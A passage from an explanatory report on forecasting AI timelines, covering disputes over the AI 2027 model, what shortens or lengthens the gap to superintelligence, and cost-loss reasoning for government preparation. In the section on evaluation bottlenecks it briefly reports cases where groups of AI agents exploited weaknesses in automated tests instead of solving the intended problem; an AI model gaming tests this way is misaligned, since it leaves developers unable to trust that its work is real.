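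The superexponential curve remains in dispute. The project keeps it as its central assumption because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point rise without limit. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't establish when or how sharply. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a rerun of the old code with the probability of superexponential growth set to almost zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes titotal's challenge but finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a match between the model and past data.

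The replacement model still has this problem. Changing one of its 33 inputs, which controls how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kokotajlo found a smaller effect in December 2025, when switching to a purely exponential trend delayed his date by five years. The project's summer 2026 update calls the disagreement over this curve a huge weakness of the time-horizon method, which is one reason the project now prefers coding uplift. On this point, titotal's criticism has largely prevailed, although the project's dates have since moved earlier.

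### What makes the gap short or long

That dispute was mostly about when the first milestone arrives. The length of the gap depends more on what happens once AI does the research itself. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but the remaining ideas also become harder to find. The balance between these two effects determines whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last or more. If the first doubling takes a year, small differences in this ratio soon become large ones:

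| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 30% less | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |
| The same | 5 years | 10 years |
| 20% more | 7.4 years | 26 years |

The top row is close to the assumption behind *AI 2027*. The bottom row is the median case in the newer model if only research taste improves. Doublings get faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations. Computing power also grows in that model, so its gaps are shorter than the bottom row shows.

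*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, gives a broader account. It describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new methods, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. It doesn't forecast a date. Its gap is also longer by definition than those in the surveys, because it runs from AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks to a system that can outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a problem for ten years.

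More computing power could shorten the gap even without cleverer AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms multiply "effective compute" by 1.5, 2.5 and 3 a year respectively, or roughly 10 in all. At that rate, an AI company could run a thousand times as many copies of a human-level system after three years. If millions of fast copies can work together well, the group might be superintelligent even if no single copy is. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and the thousandfold increase would take 4.6 years.

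Growth in computing power may also make it matter less that research gets harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep chips improving at their historical rate. Training that many people took decades. If effective compute grew tenfold per year, a company could have 18 times as many artificial researchers in about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues conclude that harder research may be only a minor obstacle if AI can do the thinking.

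The time experiments take is a harder limit to overcome. Artificial researchers would still have to wait for large training runs, chemical reactions and new chip factories. AI trained mostly on human writing may also be poor at forming truly new concepts. If it has to discover them through physical experiments, the gap will depend on how fast those experiments can be run, however fast the AI thinks.

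Evaluation could become another bottleneck. Developers need a way to tell whether a change has improved a system, and above human level they can't compare its work with a person's. Genewein and colleagues cite recent cases in which groups of AI agents exploited weaknesses in automated tests instead of solving the intended problem. Self-improvement based on bad tests could stall or make the systems worse.

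Money, electricity or training data could also run short, and governments could slow development after an accident or a public backlash. Most of these obstacles could delay HLMI as well as superintelligence, which supports a positive link between the lengths of the two stages. But evaluation becomes much harder once AI surpasses people, so it could delay superintelligence for a long time even if HLMI arrives early.

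Genewein and colleagues warn that a median forecast may not be very informative for decisions under such conditions. Small differences in growth rates compound quickly. Over ten years, fourfold annual growth gives a factor of about a million and tenfold growth gives a factor of 10 billion, so a median between two such futures may not resemble either.

### Simulations beside surveys

Simulating every stage avoids several problems with chaining survey medians. Each run follows one sequence of events with fixed definitions, so the gap always starts where the first stage ends. The stages can share causes, and a run in which progress stalls can end without superintelligence. Readers can also see which assumption produces an early date and change that assumption, whereas a survey respondent who writes "2040" gives no reasons to test.

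However, these forecasts depend on very few people. A survey of 1,580 researchers may contain only a handful of independent forecasts, but a model by three colleagues probably contains even fewer. Those who build such models may also be unusual. In 2021 Lifland himself acknowledged that people drawn to AI safety might tend to be those who expect AI soon.

Agreement between models adds evidence only if the models differ in substance. METR's simpler model has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the project's model, and predicts that 99% of AI research and development will be automated in about 2032, close to the project's dates at the time. But the simpler model's author had already studied and summarised the larger one, and both forecasts concern automated AI research, not superintelligence.

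*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that the field's influential models lack independent validation. It recommends testing them as climate and economic models are tested, including by systematically comparing them with what actually happens. The AI Futures Project has started to do this for its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimates that AI has advanced at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This supports the scenario's account of the early stages, but it can't yet test the part that matters most for the gap.

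The simplest way to combine simulations with survey forecasts is to treat each modeller's adjusted curve as one expert's forecast and pool it with the others. Kokotajlo and Lifland have thought about the path to superintelligence far longer than most survey respondents, so their curves should get more weight than an average respondent's. However, running a simulation thousands of times doesn't justify counting each run as a separate expert.

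## Using an aggregate date in a decision

Someone who has to name one year for superintelligence and wants to be off by as few years as possible on average should name her median date. Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the best guess depends on how errors are measured. The median minimises the expected absolute error, and the mean minimises the expected squared error.

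Moving her guess one year later reduces her error by a year if superintelligence comes after the new guess, and increases it by a year if superintelligence comes before the old one. Moving later therefore helps as long as a later arrival is more likely than an earlier one. This stops being true at the 50% point, so the median is her best guess.

This reasoning treats guessing a year too late as just as bad as guessing a year too early. If each year too late were nine times as bad as each year too early, she should choose her 10% date instead. For the curves fitted to Müller and Bostrom's survey, assuming independent stages, that would move her guess from 2059 to the early 2030s.

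### When preparation pays

A government deciding whether to prepare for superintelligence needs to know how likely it is to arrive before some deadline, and how much harm being unprepared would cause. Like most decisions, this one doesn't require guessing the year superintelligence will arrive.

Suppose preparing costs 1 unit whatever happens, and being unprepared costs 20 units if superintelligence exists by 2040. If p is the probability of arrival by 2040, not preparing costs 20 × p on average. That equals the cost of preparing when p is 1 ÷ 20, so preparing has the lower average cost when p exceeds 5%. Weather forecasters use the same model for storm warnings. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google DeepMind's weather model, gives the rule that a user should act whenever the probability exceeds the ratio of cost to loss, which differs between users.

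Now take two forecasts with the same median date (the numbers are invented):

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2060 | 2060 |
| Chance by 2040 | 2% | 20% |
| Expected cost of preparing | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of not preparing | 0.4 | 4 |
| Cheaper choice | Don't prepare | Prepare |

A headline would give 2060 for both forecasts. On lognormal curves starting in 2026, the narrow forecast reaches a 90% probability of superintelligence in about 2085 and the wide one in about 2157 (this report's calculation, as are those below without a named source). The wide forecast, the one that justifies preparation, therefore also has the later 90% date.

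A decision-maker can make the same choice using dates instead of probabilities, as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) shows for weather forecasts. With a 5% threshold, the date to check is the one by which the forecast gives a 5% chance of superintelligence, which is about 2043 on the narrow curve and 2032 on the wide one. Preparation for 2040 is worthwhile only if that date is earlier than 2040. The median would be the right date to check only if preparation cost half as much as the loss.

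The 5% threshold applies only if preparation prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a quarter, it saves 5 units instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 20%. The probability from the wide forecast would then equal the threshold.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues add that the threshold needs adjusting if the forecast isn't reliable. If events that forecasters call 2% likely happen 6% of the time, a user with a 5% threshold should act on a forecast of 2%. Meteorologists can make this correction using past forecasts, but there is no such record for superintelligence. A low threshold also depends on the early tail of the curve, where fitted curves can be far from a person's answers.

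Disagreement between experts affects a decision only when the probability threshold for acting lies between their forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and AI experts gave 9%. Someone with a 5% threshold would act on the second forecast but not the first. For 2050, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 20.5% for superforecasters and 45.5% for all the tournament's experts. Both are above 5%, so the same person can act without deciding whom to believe.

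### A warning from a minority

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of forecasters. The groups define AGI differently, and the year by which they give it a 25% chance ranges from 2026 for the leaders of AI companies to 2047 for the tournament's superforecasters. The review argues that such disagreement doesn't justify inaction. If 30% of experts say your plane will explode and 70% say it won't, you shouldn't ignore the warning just because they disagree.

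This is right about consensus, but the example makes the choice look easier than it is for AI. If dying is 100,000 times as bad for a passenger as taking a later flight, she should wait whenever the chance of a fatal crash exceeds 0.001%, and a warning from a single engineer might be enough. Monitoring AI systems may be a similarly small burden, but halting a whole line of research is a large one. If a measure is half as bad as the harm it would prevent, even a 30% chance of that harm doesn't justify it.

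A share of experts also isn't a probability, and the probability we get from a group of experts depends on how we weight them. Suppose 30% of experts give superintelligence a 20% chance by 2040 and the rest give it 1%. The average is 6.7%, just above the 5% threshold. If we think the more worried experts are less reliable and give each of them half weight, the average falls to 4.4%, just below it. Aircraft engineers have accident records that show how much weight their warnings deserve, but forecasters of superintelligence have no such records. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that company leaders have reasons to hype their work, and gives some weight to every group.

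The minority's warning also differs from a warning that a plane will explode, because superintelligence might turn out well. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents about the long-run impact of HLMI on humanity. On average, respondents assigned 52% to a good or extremely good outcome, 17% to a neutral one, 13% to a bad one and 18% to an existential catastrophe. The figure for catastrophe was 24% among participants in the AGI conferences and 8% among the most-cited authors.

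If the loss of 20 units occurs only when the outcome is bad, these answers can reverse the decision. In the wide forecast, multiplying a 20% chance of arrival by a 31% chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome gives 6.2%, so preparing is still worthwhile. Counting only catastrophes gives 3.6%, which is too low to justify preparing. Both results assume that the outcome doesn't depend on the date, but an early arrival would leave less time to make the technology safe.

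Acting too early can also do harm beyond the money spent. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, list rules that small companies can't afford to follow, limits on AI tools that could be used for defence, and research that nobody starts. They warn that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. In the example, suppose a false alarm costs 4 units in addition to the 1 unit for preparing:

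1. Preparing now costs 1 + 4 × (1 − p) on average.
2. Not preparing still costs 20 × p.
3. The two are equal when 5 = 24 × p, so the threshold is 20.8%.

The wide forecast's 20% chance is now slightly too low to justify action. Whether to act on a minority's warning can therefore depend as much on the side effects of the response as on the forecast.

### Waiting for better evidence

Besides preparing now or never preparing, a government could wait a few years to see whether experts come closer to agreement. Holden Karnofsky argues against waiting on his blog, Cold Takes. He accepts that the group of people discussing the arrival of advanced AI is too small, homogeneous and insular, but thinks there isn't time to wait for a mature field with a robust consensus.

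The risk of waiting depends on the early part of the curve. Suppose a government waits until 2031, by which time the evidence has settled whether superintelligence will arrive by 2040. On the wide curve, superintelligence has about a 3.5% chance of arriving by 2031.

- It loses 20 units if superintelligence arrives before 2031: 3.5% × 20 = 0.70.
- It pays 1 unit if it learns that superintelligence will arrive between 2031 and 2040: 16.5% × 1 = 0.17.

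The total is 0.87 units, slightly less than the 1 unit for preparing at once, so waiting is barely worthwhile even if the evidence in 2031 is perfect. If the evidence is inconclusive and the government prepares in 2031 anyway, the expected cost is about 1.7 units. On the narrow curve, the chance of arrival by 2031 is practically zero, so waiting carries practically no risk. Karnofsky's case against waiting is therefore strong for people whose forecasts resemble the wide curve and weak for those whose forecasts resemble the narrow one, though both groups would give 2060 as their median.

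### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising a plan around one date. They compare this with military planners, who prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have severe consequences. They argue that government agencies should include an early arrival of AGI among the contingencies they prepare for.

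They separate investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical staff and the capacity to test AI systems, from policies that make sense only on some timelines. Strict near-term safety rules assume an early arrival, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes a late one. They also want different policies to respond to different evidence:

- Security measures should respond to what AI systems have demonstrably become able to do, even before anyone sells them.
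- Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts say, since programmes take years to mature.
- Help for workers can respond to measured job losses, but governments need to build the means of providing it in advance.

They recommend setting concrete triggers for reassessing policies that depend on timelines. Their examples are AI systems that can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind plans that count on superintelligence arriving late.

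They don't want such triggers to set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their significance once they are reached. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, without any dramatic change in policy. But that history is also a reason to avoid triggers that commit nobody to anything. A reasonable middle course would be to set in advance who must review which policy and by when, while leaving the decision open.

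Planning by scenario also still requires probabilities, because an agency that can prepare for only five contingencies may have to choose them from fifty. And there is no evidence yet that this kind of planning works for AI. The review synthesizes published work. Language models drafted most of it, and the human authors checked and revised it. They acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if AGI arrives within a few years.

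The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports a similar view from a meeting of members of Congress and experts from research institutions, who broadly agreed that the risks could be significant even if timelines stay uncertain. In their view, the risks grow as AI systems become more capable and don't depend on a single milestone. If so, some preparations would need a deadline well before the date forecast for superintelligence.

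### The case for a single number

There are still good reasons to publish a median date. Gneiting thinks forecasts should take the form of probabilities, but he accepts that forecasters often have to give a single value because of reporting requirements, markets or communication.

A single median date is easy to compare over time. The AI Futures Project could report in one sentence how Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had changed, and then list the reasons. Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift towards earlier dates a robust signal, although they rate specific dates as weak evidence. Detecting that shift required comparable figures from different years.

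A single number also makes it harder to pick a convenient result, which was one of Adamczewski's reasons for combining the questions about tasks and occupations.

Finally, readers can use a date to hold its author to account. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Grilo (2025) offers an even bet of $10,000 that superintelligence, as Metaculus defines it, won't arrive by the end of 2028. Anyone whose median date is earlier should in principle accept, but a winner might not be paid, or might not be alive to collect. Grilo's example assumes an 80% chance of payment if superintelligence arrives. The bet then breaks even for someone who thinks arrival by the deadline is 56% likely, so refusing it doesn't show that a person's median is later than 2028.

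If their dates will be scored after the event, forecasters have to know in advance whether to supply a mean, a median or a most likely year. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, Gneiting compared a statistician who knew the true process and forecast the mean with a pessimist who always gave the same tiny value. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, because the mean is not the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error. Even when forecasters know which to supply, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a median was good, since an arrival in 2045 is compatible with a median of 2060.

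A single-number forecast can give the probability by a fixed date instead of the median date. "A 20% chance by 2040" is as easy to state, track or bet on as "2060", and it is more useful to anyone who would act on a low probability. The median can also stay at 2060 while the chance by 2040 rises from 2% to 20%, so a record of medians alone could leave out the most important change.

A good compromise is to give two points on the curve, as AI Impacts recommends, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103 for full automation. For readers who need something simpler, Adamczewski, quoted by Grilo, suggests saying that full automation is most likely to become feasible between those years. Without the percentages, though, a reader could easily take 2048 for the earliest realistic date, when the chance of feasibility by then is already 20% in the survey.

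### Reading "experts expect superintelligence by 2060"

Anyone using a published date needs seven pieces of information. The table lists them for the date that Tim Urban published on Wait But Why (2015).

| What to find out | The 2060 date |
|---|---|
| The event | Machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, following machines that do most professions at least as well as a typical human |
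| The conditions | No major disruption to science before HLMI; no such condition afterwards |
| The chance of no arrival | Unknown; the HLMI dates leave out "never" answers, and the question about the gap didn't offer that option |
| Several quantiles | None from the respondents; fitted curves with independent stages give 10% by the early 2030s and 90% by the late 2120s |
| The range between people | Composite dates from 2047 for the AGI conferences to 2080 for the most-cited authors, with a lognormal gap |
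| The pooling rule | Survey medians for each question, joined by Urban's estimate of a 20-year gap |
| The survey date | 2012–13 |

Recent surveys, such as the 2026 round by the Forecasting Research Institute, can supply much more of this.

The survey date matters even if nobody has changed their mind. The fitted curves give superintelligence about a 22% chance by 2040, but about 4 percentage points of that is for arrival before 2026. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the start of 2026, the chance by 2040 falls to about 18%.

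Two words in the original sentence are also misleading. "Expect" suggests a confident prediction, when 2060 is meant to be a date with even odds. "Experts" suggests that they named the year. An accurate version is longer:

Respondents to a 2012–13 survey gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This estimate assumes no major disruption to science and excludes people who answered "never". The median estimate of the chance that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow within 30 years was 75%. No respondent gave a date for superintelligence. The blogger Tim Urban got 2060 by adding his own estimate of a 20-year gap to 2040.

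Someone making a decision about 2040 doesn't need the 2060 date. With the costs in the first example, she only needs to know whether the chance of superintelligence by 2040 exceeds 5%, and the fitted curves put it at about 18%. If she also thinks, like the forecaster with no median date, that superintelligence has only a 48% chance of ever existing, her estimate of the chance by 2040 is still more than 8%, so she should prepare for it even though she has no median date.
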